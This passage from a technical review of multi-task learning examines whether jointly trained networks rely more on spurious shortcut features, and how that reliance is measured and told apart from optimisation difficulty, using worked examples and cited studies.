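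This supports the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that adding an ordinary second task increases the unevenness. The correlation includes networks trained to hide age as well as networks trained to predict it, and the clearest improvement came from hiding age, which roughly halved the unevenness. Brown and colleagues also found no significant relationship in a skin-condition classifier, although patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others and the network represented age strongly. So networks don't always use a feature as a shortcut, even when it is available and correlated with the label.

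### Reusing a feature takes less weight

Training also tends to favour small weights, and sharing one feature between tasks keeps the weights smaller than using a different feature for each. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived this result for a very simple joint network, the two-output diagonal linear network. It multiplies each input feature by a hidden weight w, shared by both tasks, and then by a separate output weight for each task. The feature's total effect on a task, β, is the product of w and that task's output weight. Lippl and Lindsey call the task of interest the main task and the other the auxiliary task.

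Many combinations of weights can produce the same β_aux and β_main. Since each output weight equals β/w, the sum of the squared weights for one feature is

w² + (β_aux² + β_main²)/w².

This is smallest when w² = √(β_aux² + β_main²), which makes the two terms equal and gives a total of 2√(β_aux² + β_main²). Adding up the features gives Lippl and Lindsey's Corollary 1: the smallest weights that fit the data also minimise

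2Σ√(β_aux² + β_main²).

Statisticians call this a group-lasso penalty. Suppose the main task needs a weight of 0.1 on some feature. That weight adds 0.2 to the penalty if the auxiliary task doesn't use the feature, but only 2(√1.01 − 1), or about 0.01, if the auxiliary task already uses it at strength 1. The scene head already uses grass, so giving grass a small weight in the cow head adds about a twentieth of the penalty that a new feature would.

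Lippl and Lindsey don't apply their penalty to correlated labels, but doing so is simple. In an extreme case where cows and grass always appear together in training, the two features are always equal, and so are the two labels. Each task then fits the data only if its weights on outline and grass sum to 1.

| Solution | Cow task (outline, grass) | Scene task (outline, grass) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
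| Each task uses its own feature | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 |
| Both tasks use grass | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Both tasks use an equal mix | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |

Any other mix of positive weights also has a penalty of 2.83, provided both tasks use the same mix. The causal solution has the largest penalty of the three, so a joint network that minimizes the penalty can't use it. Because such a network gives both tasks the same answer, it gets at least one of them wrong whenever the labels differ. For a single-task network, the penalty is 2(|β_outline| + |β_grass|), which equals 2 for the causal solution and for every positive mix. The penalty therefore doesn't stop separate networks from each using the right feature.

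When the labels always agree, the cow network and the scene network train on identical data, so nothing leads them to use different features. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted a label equally well, networks mainly represented the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. If that feature is grass, the cow-only network will use grass too, and joint training will not have made anything worse. This extreme case, where the labels always agree, is also fragile, because a single cow on a beach forces each task back to its own feature if the network has to fit the data exactly.

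### What happens when the correlation is imperfect?

A more realistic version of the calculation lets the network trade some accuracy of fit for smaller weights. This is what weight decay does, a common training method that adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Suppose the outline always matches the cow label and grass always matches the scene label, with each coded as +1 or −1. The network minimises the two tasks' mean squared errors plus 0.1 times the sum of its squared weights. Solving for the best weights at different label correlations gives these results for the cow task:

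| Label correlation m | Single-task: outline | Single-task: grass | Joint: outline | Joint: grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Here joint training does cause the reliance on grass. The penalty keeps the weight on the outline below 1, which leaves a small error that grass could partly correct. In the single-task network, adding a small weight on grass always raises the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the network doesn't use grass. In the joint network, the scene task already uses grass, so the same small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. More photographs with the same label correlation wouldn't change this, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

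The example doesn't reproduce everything that Hu and colleagues measured. The joint network still classifies every photograph correctly, although its output for a cow on a beach drops from 0.90 to 0.61 at m = 0.9. Its squared error on the training data is slightly higher than the single-task network's (0.019 against 0.010), so small weights alone can't explain why joint training would fit the training data better.

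These calculations also assume a linear network that reaches the best weights under the penalty. Lippl and Lindsey use small weights to approximate what gradient descent finds when it starts from small values. Earlier results support this approximation for two-layer networks with one output, but not for deeper ones.

Some of the theory extends beyond linear networks. Lippl and Lindsey derive the same penalty for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit acts as a feature. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) also shows that weight decay favours solutions in which each hidden unit contributes to every output.

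Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, prove that in networks with a single input, this sharing almost always occurs, even if the tasks are unrelated. Such networks have no other feature to misuse, and the sharing can help. In their demonstration, single-task networks fitted the same five points with different curves depending on their starting weights. Adding a second task with random labels made them all learn the same curve, which joined neighbouring points with straight lines. It is not yet known whether gradient descent reliably reaches such solutions.

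### The same bias helps when tasks need the same features

The penalty depends only on which features the other task uses, even if those features stop being useful when the data change. It encourages the network to reuse road edges for steering, as in Caruana's experiment, just as much as grass for recognising cows.

Lippl and Lindsey tested this with teacher-student experiments, in which a student network learns from labels produced by a teacher network with known weights. In the linear experiments, each input had 1,000 numbers, and the auxiliary task had 1,024 examples while the number for the main task varied. When both tasks depended on the same features, jointly trained students had lower test error than single-task students. Jointly trained students also did better when each task depended on 40 features and the two tasks had only 20 or 30 in common, so they could reuse the shared features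 and still learn new ones.

ReLU student networks gave similar results when the tasks shared features. But when the main task's features closely resembled the auxiliary task's without being identical, joint training helped only if main-task examples were scarce. Lippl and Lindsey explain that a joint network represents such features with separate hidden units, so the tasks can't share them.

They also tried real photographs, with two categories as the main task and 98 others as the auxiliary task. Joint training improved accuracy for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, but not for a Vision Transformer. The evidence that joint networks reuse features is fairly strong, at least for small networks. The penalty implies that this reuse produces shortcuts when labels correlate, but these experiments didn't test that because the input features were drawn independently of the tasks.

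### Small training sets let irrelevant features in by chance

The last explanation applies even when the tasks' labels are uncorrelated. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues consider a linear regression whose labels depend on some causal features plus random noise, and add one feature unrelated to the labels. With unlimited data, the best weight on that feature is zero. In a limited sample, the feature will almost always correlate slightly with the noise, and the fitted model gives it some weight because this reduces training error. That correlation doesn't recur in new data, so the weight only adds error there.

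They argue that the problem grows as more tasks add irrelevant features to the shared representation. They give no figures, but a standard formula for least-squares regression can illustrate the effect. With normally distributed inputs, n examples and p features, the expected extra test error is p/(n − p − 1) times the variance of the noise. Suppose each task has ten features and there are 200 examples. The extra error is about 5% of the noise variance for a model trained on only its own task's features, 11% with two tasks' features, and 67% with eight tasks' features.

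The statistical argument is sound, but it is a weaker explanation for the difference between joint and single-task networks. A cow-only network receives the same pixels, including the grass, and can use them to fit noise too. The argument explains the difference only if the single-task encoder removes much of the irrelevant information before it reaches the head, and Hermann and Lampinen found that this removal is partial. The proof that the extra feature raises test error also covers only models with no more parameters than training examples. For larger models, Hu and colleagues show that the irrelevant feature receives weight, but not that this makes predictions worse.

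Small samples are unlikely to explain most of the gap on Multi-MNIST. The dataset has 600,000 training images, so chance patterns in the pixels should be weak, apart from those created by using only 60 digit pairs. Small samples could matter more in the run with up to eight tasks, depending on how many examples it used.

When the main task has few examples, an irrelevant feature is also more likely to gain weight if another task already depends on it. A small sample leaves many solutions that fit the training data, and the penalty favours those that reuse the other task's features. Lippl and Lindsey found this pattern in linear networks trained jointly on few main-task examples, where the main task's weights tended to favour the features that the auxiliary task used. Their inputs were uncorrelated, so correlations between features didn't cause this.

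## How is reliance on the wrong features measured?

The main evidence that jointly trained networks rely more on other tasks' features is a single number, the spurious ratio. Hu and colleagues compute it from gradients, which measure how much a network's output changes when its input changes very slightly. Gradients can be small for a feature the network depends on, or large for a part of the image it doesn't need, so researchers also test networks by changing the input or the mix of labels.

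### The spurious ratio

For one example, let f be the network's output for the correct class. The derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which that output changes as feature j increases. Adding up its absolute value over every example in the dataset gives the network's total sensitivity to feature j:

Sⱼ = Σ |∂f/∂xⱼ|.

The spurious ratio is the non-causal features' share of the total:

spurious ratio = (sum of Sⱼ over non-causal features) / (sum of Sⱼ over all features).

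Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is causal and x₂ is not. The derivatives are 3 and 1 for every example, so the ratio is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

The calculation requires knowing which features are causal. In Multi-MNIST, it's enough to know which half of the image holds which digit. In a photograph of a cow, somebody would have to mark the cow's pixels, and even that wouldn't isolate a non-causal feature such as lighting, which affects those same pixels.

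The ratio also depends on units. Changing x₂ from millimetres to centimetres divides every value by 10. The network then needs a weight of 10 on x₂ to make the same predictions, and the ratio rises to 10/13, or about 0.77.

This matters less when two networks receive the same inputs. Measuring all the non-causal features in units ten times larger raises both networks' ratios, and the higher one stays higher, but the size of the gap changes. Hu and colleagues' ratios for Multi-SEM, 0.128 and 0.246, would become roughly 0.59 and 0.77, so joint training would no longer appear to nearly double the reliance. Multi-MNIST avoids most of this problem because both digits consist of the same kind of pixels.

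Gradients also describe only small changes around each example. For example, the best predictor of cows at m = 0.9 has log-odds of 2r plus a term for grass that levels off as the evidence s grows. When the evidence about grass is neutral (s = 0), the sensitivities to r and s are 2 and 1.6, so grass accounts for 44% of the total. In a photograph full of unmistakable grass (s = 3), the sensitivity to s drops to 0.04 and grass accounts for only 2%. Yet the grass in that photograph multiplies the odds of a cow by 8.8, and replacing it with equally unmistakable sand (s = −3) would divide the odds by about 78. A network whose response to grass has levelled off, or saturated, can therefore have a low spurious ratio and still depend heavily on grass.

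A ratio above zero also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Hu and colleagues' single-task networks had ratios well above zero too, and when features are correlated, some reliance on the less predictive one can be optimal. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the reliance beyond the optimal amount. They test a trained network on 900 inputs that cover an even grid of values for two features, and score how closely its decisions follow each feature. The score runs from −1, for a network that uses only the more predictive feature, to 1, for one that uses only the shortcut. They then subtract the score of the optimal classifier for the same data.

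This measure separates a network's own bias from what the training data reward, but it doesn't measure how badly the network will do after a shift. In the cow example, a network trained at m = 0.9 that learned to follow only the grass would have no excess reliance, yet its accuracy would drop to 14% at m = 0.1.

### Do gradients show which features a network uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the parts of an input with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, as such measures assume. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption held, the first network would be more accurate.

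For standard image classifiers on two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet), the first network was less accurate when the images kept fewer than 40% of their pixels. For small fully connected networks, the gradients passed the test on photographs of house numbers but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

A second experiment, closer to Multi-MNIST, used images with two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern that was the same in every image. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so they weren't using it. But their gradients highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top,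 the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradients for one image also highlight places where the useful feature appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a simplified setting with a very wide network, and demonstrate it with inputs of ten numbers, where the informative number could be in any of five positions. An ordinary network was equally sensitive to all five positions in every example. If the other four positions were counted as non-causal, the network would have a spurious ratio of 0.8, even though it made no errors and used no shortcut.

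Multi-MNIST should largely avoid this problem, because each task's digit is always on the same side. But in ordinary photographs, cows and grass can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so a cow classifier might be sensitive to a patch of grass simply because other photographs have a cow there.

Shah and colleagues found much more reliable gradients in networks made robust by adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to mislead the network. A later study, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), found that the gradients of accurate, moderately robust networks correspond to changes a person would recognise as meaningful, but those of weakly or excessively robust networks do not. Making networks robust before measuring them would also change what they learn, so the measurements might not apply to the original networks.

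Researchers can also check a measure on networks whose important features are already known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to build such networks. Researchers first reassign some labels so that the original features predict them less well, then add a new feature that matches the new labels, such as a watermark at the top or bottom edge. A network with high accuracy must be using the watermark, so a sound measure should identify the watermark as important. Researchers could calibrate the spurious ratio in the same way, by making the right-digit label depend on the left digit to varying degrees and checking whether the ratio rises with the dependence.

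*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also used networks with known differences in feature importance, and found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to credit features that don't matter. Shah and colleagues note that plain gradients made fewer of these errors than several more elaborate methods.

Gradients sometimes agree with behaviour. In Hermann and colleagues' bird experiments, networks trained on small birds tended to classify by background, while those trained on large birds relied more on the bird. Attribution maps from several methods, some gradient-based, showed the same difference.

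### Changing the input or the mix of labels

The most direct test of whether the cow head uses grass is to replace the grass and see whether the prediction changes. In Multi-MNIST, an experimenter could keep the right digit, replace the left one with a different digit, and count how many right-digit predictions change. This test still requires knowing which part of the input belongs to which task, but it doesn't depend on units, and it can reveal reliance that saturation hides.

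A prediction might change only because the new pixels look different. As a control, the experimenter could paste in another handwritten version of the same left digit. If that changes about as many predictions as pasting in a different digit, the network isn't responding specifically to which digit is there. Photographs are harder to edit, since pasting a cow onto a beach can leave visible edges or mismatched shadows that affect the prediction.

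Without editing the inputs, researchers can measure accuracy separately for each combination of labels, including the one where the network does worst. Hermann and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, using "attractive" as the label to predict and "smiling" as the other attribute. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* defines a shortcut feature by comparing two features based on how the network performs when they point to different answers.

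The next table shows the results of these tests for three predictors from the cow example, where the outline is right 80% of the time and grass matches the scene label 95% of the time. The first predictor uses only the outline. The second uses only grass and is calibrated for m = 0.9. The third is the best predictor for m = 0.7. It takes its answer from the outline and uses grass only to adjust its confidence. The loss is the usual one for classification, which penalises confident mistakes most.

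| Test | Outline only | Grass only | Outline, with grass adjusting confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the labels agree | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the labels differ | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Answers that change when grass and sand change places | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average loss when the labels agree | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Average loss when the labels differ | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.77 |

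Both the accuracy test and the swap test miss the third predictor's reliance on grass. But the predictor's loss is more than twice as high when the labels differ, so recording its predicted probabilities as well as its answers would reveal this reliance.

Testing each combination requires labels for both tasks and enough examples of the rare combinations. With 25 photographs of cows on beaches, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 10 points. Eight yes-or-no tasks have 256 combinations of labels, many of which may be missing from the data. A low score can also have another cause, such as the cows on beaches being further from the camera. Comparing the joint network with a single-task network on the same photographs helps rule this out.

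Researchers can also plot accuracy against the label correlation m. When the test sets differ only in how often the labels agree,

accuracy at m = m × (accuracy when the labels agree) + (1 − m) × (accuracy when they differ).

The plot is therefore a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two accuracies. For the grass-only predictor, the slope is 0.9, so accuracy drops by 9 points for every 0.1 decrease in m. For the outline-only predictor, the slope is zero. The plot shows how much a given shift would lower accuracy, but it has the same limitations as the two accuracies that determine it.

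Training new networks at several values of m changes what they learn, so unlike a sweep over test sets, it can test whether label correlation causes the reliance.

### When the features are unknown

Many datasets, such as the MovieLens collection of film ratings, have no list of causal features and no easy way to remove one feature from the input. To look for spurious correlations in MovieLens, Hu and colleagues compared gradients on validation data with gradients on training data for each of the network's modules, which are encoders that its tasks can use. In their case study, they single out the fifth module.

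A module that helps a task in training but harms it on validation data may have been serving as a shortcut. In the cow example, we can code the labels and features as +1 or −1 and fit a linear predictor at m = 0.9 by minimising the mean squared error. The fitted weights are 0.36 on the outline and 0.57 on grass. On the training data, the gradient of the error with respect to each weight is zero, because no small change would improve the fit. On validation data with m = 0.5, the gradient is +1.13 for grass and −0.49 for the outline, so the error would drop if the predictor relied less on grass and more on the outline.

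The sign matters as well as the size, because the outline's gradient also changes even though the outline is causal. If one module carries both features, their effects partly cancel. The label correlation must also differ between the training and validation data. In a random split of a single dataset, grass would predict cows about equally well in both parts, so the comparison would miss the shortcut.

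The two gradients can also differ because of overfitting or because people's taste in films changed between the two sets. Nobody knows the true causal features of a film rating, so the MovieLens case study can illustrate how a module might be spurious, but it can't show whether the method identifies the right one.

Researchers also use probing, where they train a small predictor to predict an attribute from a network's representation. Probing shows what information the representation contains, but a task head may not use that information. The medical-imaging toolkit *ShortKit-ML* describes shortcut detection as split across largely parallel traditions, including probing, fairness evaluation and causal inference.

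Brown and colleagues probed a network trained only to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and could estimate patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The fluid-detection network had learned something about age without being trained on age labels, but that alone didn't show that age affected its diagnoses.

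One test for shortcut learning uses a second task head to vary how clearly a network encodes a patient attribute such as race. Among networks trained to detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more clearly tended to have less equal error rates between Black and White patients, with a rank correlation of 0.469. Some of the networks had more equal error rates than the original network and diagnosed patients just as well.

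The method requires labels for the suspected attribute, though not marked pixels, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It also takes a lot of computation, because each analysis used 125 networks, five for each of 25 settings of the second head's influence. The altered training may also affect other features that go with the attribute, which makes it harder to tell whether the attribute alone caused the change in behaviour.

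### Looking for shortcuts in the labels

Chai and colleagues use the labels to look for spurious links between tasks. They resample the data by class, so that one answer to a task becomes more or less common, and compare the correlation between two tasks' labels before and after. They use the difference to decide which other tasks are spurious for a given task, then train that task's head to ignore information about them.

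Suppose a collection has 500 photographs with cows, 475 of them in pastures, and 500 without cows, 25 of them in pastures. The correlation coefficient between the cow and pasture labels is 0.90. Now keep a random fifth of the cow photographs, which leaves about 95 in pastures and 5 on beaches, and keep all the others. The coefficient drops to 0.84. The same resampling at other values of m gives these results:

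| Label correlation m in the original data | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The change is zero when the labels are unrelated, as it should be, but it is also zero when they always agree, even though grass could then replace the outline entirely as a clue to cows in the training data. The change peaks in between, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean a stronger incentive to use the shortcut.

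The calculation also gives the same result whether the link between the labels is temporary or permanent, so somebody still has to judge whether the link will hold in new data. The result depends only on how common pastures are among photographs with and without cows, and random resampling within each group leaves those proportions roughly the same. The coefficient would change by just as much if cows stood in pastures 95% of the time everywhere.

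The measure uses only labels, so it requires no trained network or knowledge of the input features. But labels alone can show only that a shortcut is possible, not that a network has used it.

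## Could optimisation difficulty explain the same result?

Most research on negative transfer attributes it to optimisation difficulty rather than shortcuts. On this view, joint training is harder for gradient descent and leaves the network under-trained on some tasks. Standley and colleagues list several possible reasons: the network may need to learn the tasks at different rates, one task may dominate training, the tasks' gradients may interfere, and a sum of losses may be harder to minimise than each loss alone. If any of these explained the lower test accuracy that Hu and colleagues measured, there would be less reason to attribute it to shortcuts.

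### How tasks interfere during training

A task's gradient on the shared encoder is the direction of parameter change that raises the task's loss fastest. Joint training adds the tasks' gradients and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the sum. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When two tasks' gradients conflict, a small step directly against one task's gradient raises the other task's loss.

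Suppose an encoder has only two parameters, and the cow task's gradient is (1, 0) while the scene task's gradient is (−2, 2). Their sum is (−1, 2), so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters by (0.01, −0.02). To a first approximation, this raises the cow loss by 0.01 and lowers the scene loss by 0.06.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

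g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

and does the same for g₂, using the original g₁. In the example, g₁·g₂ is −2. The cow gradient becomes (1, 0) + (2/8)(−2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the original scene gradient. The scene gradient becomes (−2, 2) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the original cow gradient. Their sum is (0.5, 2.5), and the same step size now lowers the cow loss by 0.005 and the scene loss by 0.04. Both tasks improve, although the total loss drops by slightly less than before (0.045 instead of 0.05). PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged, and with more than two tasks it works through the others in random order.

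As the example shows, conflict alone doesn't stop the total loss from falling. Yu and colleagues argue that it does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that the slope changes a lot within a single step. The step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than their gradients suggest. They prove that under these conditions, if the step is large enough, PCGrad reaches a lower total loss after one step than ordinary gradient descent. The theorem is about training loss, so it doesn't establish which network will do better on new data.

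*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) deals with differences in gradient size by adjusting each task's gradient during training to keep the tasks in balance. It reports higher accuracy and less overfitting than with single-task networks. Another method, MGDA, searches for a step that lowers every task's loss at once.

### What each explanation predicts

If interference leaves a joint network under-trained, it should fit its training data worse than the single-task baseline. Hu and colleagues found that their joint networks fit the training data at least as well as the baseline, so they conclude that optimisation difficulty didn't cause the drop in test accuracy. Ordinary overfitting, another possible explanation, predicts a different pattern. The table gives the joint network's expected results relative to the baseline.

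| Explanation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, same distribution | Test accuracy, changed label correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-training | Lower | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Ordinary overfitting | Same or higher | Lower | Lower |
| Shortcut use | Same or higher | Same or higher | Lower |
| Hu and colleagues' result | Slightly higher | Not reported | Lower |

The entries for under-training say "usually" because stopping training early can also reduce overfitting, and so raise test accuracy.

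The result is evidence against simple under-training, but it is consistent with both overfitting and shortcut learning. Fitting noise can also raise the spurious ratio, so only the missing score in the middle column could distinguish between the two.

Training accuracy is also a coarse measure of how well optimisation went. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51 on that example, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01, but both predictions count as correct. Two networks with equal training accuracy can therefore have different training losses.

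### Do methods that prevent conflict improve test results?

If conflict between tasks were the main cause of negative transfer, methods that reduce it, such as PCGrad, should reliably improve test performance. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with simply adding up the losses. The comparison used three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, and every method had standard safeguards against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum.

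Kurin and colleagues then removed the safeguards against overfitting on CelebA. The plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss close to its lowest possible value, so optimisation wasn't difficult. The specialised methods overfitted later than the plain sum did, much as a network with weight decay would. MGDA and a similar method also ended with higher training losses. Kurin and colleagues suggest that such methods sometimes help by making the network fit the training data less closely, rather than by improving that fit.

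Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained networks to translate English into French and one other language, and varied how often each language appeared in training. Each mix gave a different trade-off between performance on the two languages. A fixed mix could match every trade-off that the specialised optimisation methods reached.

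Their results for French and Romanian show that training loss can be a poor guide to test loss. There were about 41 million French examples and about 610,000 Romanian ones. On the training data, a lower loss in one language clearly meant a higher loss in the other. On the test data this trade-off disappeared, and sampling the languages at rates of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results for both. The specialised methods weighted the two languages almost equally and did significantly worse.

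Xin and colleagues also attribute some of the gains in earlier papers to poor tuning. When they simulated coarse searches over three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the best result varied six to seven times as much as it did between random starting points. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA range from 8.25% to 10.82%. Differences of two or three points between networks can therefore depend on tuning. However, Hu and colleagues chose their basic Multi-MNIST settings on the joint network, which should have favoured that network.

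More recent work is more favourable to the specialised methods. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) tested them on more complex problems and found that they perform well against equal weights, though fixed weights can compete with them. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the sizes of the tasks' gradients and imbalance in their training. Scaling the losses by gradient size worked about as well as a computationally intensive search for the best weights. So the balance between tasks clearly affects results on some datasets, even if elaborate methods for handling conflict add little.

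### Comparing networks at the same training loss

Mueller and colleagues tested the optimisation explanation more directly. They measured training loss and test performance after every pass through the training data, then compared joint and single-task networks at similar training losses. If joint training only left a task under-trained, both networks would follow the same curve of test performance against training loss, and the joint network would stop earlier on that curve. A difference in test performance at equal training loss must therefore have another cause.

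They used several collections of tasks:

- FashionMTL, which they built from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The main task had 25,000 pictures. The second task had another 25,000, with either the correct labels or randomly shuffled ones.
- CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that they divided into 20 tasks, such as telling five kinds of fish apart.
- CelebA, with its 40 attributes.
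- Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. One task labels every pixel by the type of object and the other estimates its distance.
- GLUE, a set of eight language tasks.

They also describe a collection of three MNIST-like tasks. For each collection, they searched for good settings, then trained networks from three random starting points. They trained the joint and single-task networks for the same number of steps with the same optimiser.

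In all five listed collections, on tasks that gained or lost substantially from joint training, the joint and single-task networks already differed on test data at equal training loss long before either finished learning. In FashionMTL, the gap was visible when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value of about 0.0001. In the other collections, it appeared at losses of around 1 or 0.1, in some cases more than a million times the final loss. These gaps were larger than two standard deviations and often lasted for the rest of training.

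Mueller and colleagues then looked for a property of training that could explain why some tasks gained and others lost. They chose three that researchers had linked to test performance in single-task networks:

- Sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a very small change to the parameters can cause.
- Fisher information, as they measured it, is the average squared size of the gradient when the labels come from the network's own predictions. Very high values early in training tend to go with worse test performance.
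- Gradient coherence describes how well the gradients of individual examples agree. They measured it by the variance of those gradients, so a higher number means less agreement.

If one of these properties explained the result, that property would have to get worse in the tasks that joint training harmed and better in the tasks it helped. The CIFAR-100 results don't show that pattern. Each figure is the joint network's value minus the single-task network's.

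| CIFAR-100 task | Test accuracy, points | Sharpness | Fisher information | Gradient variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit and vegetables | −8.81 | +0.17 | +8.1 | +790.0 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.11 | +0.13 | −45.6 | +697.4 |
| Large carnivores | −3.39 | +0.04 | −212.9 | −0.3 |
| Medium mammals | −2.89 | +0.05 | +30.7 | +10.9 |
| Fish | +3.49 | +0.05 | +19.3 | +10.8 |
| Invertebrates | +3.53 | +0.07 | +19.8 | +1.4 |
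| Large herbivores | +3.92 | +0.05 | +49.7 | +11.1 |

Joint training made the solutions sharper for every task, including the three it helped. Fisher information rose for all three of those tasks and fell for two of the four that lost accuracy. The two tasks that lost most also had the largest increases in sharpness and gradient variance, so these properties may be related to the largest losses. But the large carnivores task lost 3.39 points even though its sharpness increased less than that of the fish task, and some of the changes in the table are too small or too variable to be significant.

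In FashionMTL, the three measures were as good as the single-task network's or better, whether the second task helped or harmed.

Training loss, sharpness and Fisher information couldn't explain the effects of PCGrad, GradNorm and MGDA. Most tasks showed no significant change under these methods. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad improved the results of some tasks and worsened others, yet in all four tasks it affected, it raised the lowest training loss the network reached and improved sharpness and Fisher information.

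*Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2025) reports that controlling the size of the gradient by perturbing the network's parameters improves test performance across a range of applications. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a change that helps many networks does not necessarily explain why joint training helps some tasks and harms others.

### Does more conflict mean lower test accuracy?

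Mueller and colleagues also varied the amount of gradient conflict. They picked three CIFAR-100 tasks as main tasks and trained each with random sets of other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. They measured how closely the main task's gradient matched the gradient used in training.

More conflict between tasks was associated with higher sharpness, Fisher information and gradient variance, so conflict did make optimisation worse by these measures. But conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For the fish task, the set of companion tasks that conflicted most gave the highest test accuracy.

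This result may not apply to every kind of joint training. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradient conflict reveals how tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. The CIFAR-100 tasks share none, because each photograph belongs to only one of the 20 groups. Conflict between the fish task and the fruit task may therefore partly reflect differences between the photographs. Conflict might be more informative in Hu and colleagues' setting, where every photograph has both a cow label and a scene label.

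### Why this doesn't establish shortcuts

Mueller and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that joint networks do worse because they are under-trained. They don't show that shortcuts are the cause, and several details suggest that the cause in their experiments was something else.

The test data came from the training distribution, so a shortcut that depends on label correlation would have kept working. In CIFAR-100, no photograph has labels for two tasks, so there is no label correlation to exploit, yet joint training lowered test accuracy on the fruit and vegetables task by almost nine points.

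The shuffled labels in FashionMTL are further evidence of a cause other than shortcut learning. They have no real connection to the pictures, so the second task can't supply a feature that reliably predicts the first task's labels, even in training. The second task still lowered test accuracy. This may be because the encoder had to memorise individual pictures to fit the random labels, which filled the shared representation with details that don't help it recognise clothes.

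Mueller and colleagues' networks also differ from Hu and colleagues' in how well they fitted the training data. The joint networks usually ended with a higher training loss than the single-task networks, so under-training may still have contributed to some of the final differences. This is consistent with Kurin and colleagues' finding that joint training brings the loss close to its minimum, because a loss of 0.001 is close to zero but still a hundred times larger than 0.00001.

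Mueller and colleagues tested only a few properties of optimisation, and they leave open whether another property would predict which tasks do worse under joint training. They still think that conflict early in training may affect test performance. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that reducing the training loss further would close the gap in test performance.

### Too little room in the shared encoder

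A joint network might also do worse because its encoder can't hold everything the tasks need. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats negative transfer as a consequence of this limit, which no method of adjusting gradients can remove. Khan measures the encoder's capacity C as the largest amount of information, in bits, that the representation can hold about the input. The overlap between the tasks' labels, which information theorists call total correlation, is TC. Khan proves that

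(information about label 1) + (information about label 2) + … ≤ C + TC.

If the labels are unrelated, TC is zero and the tasks must divide the capacity between them, so giving each of eight tasks one bit of information takes at least eight bits of capacity. If the labels overlap, one bit can serve more than one task.

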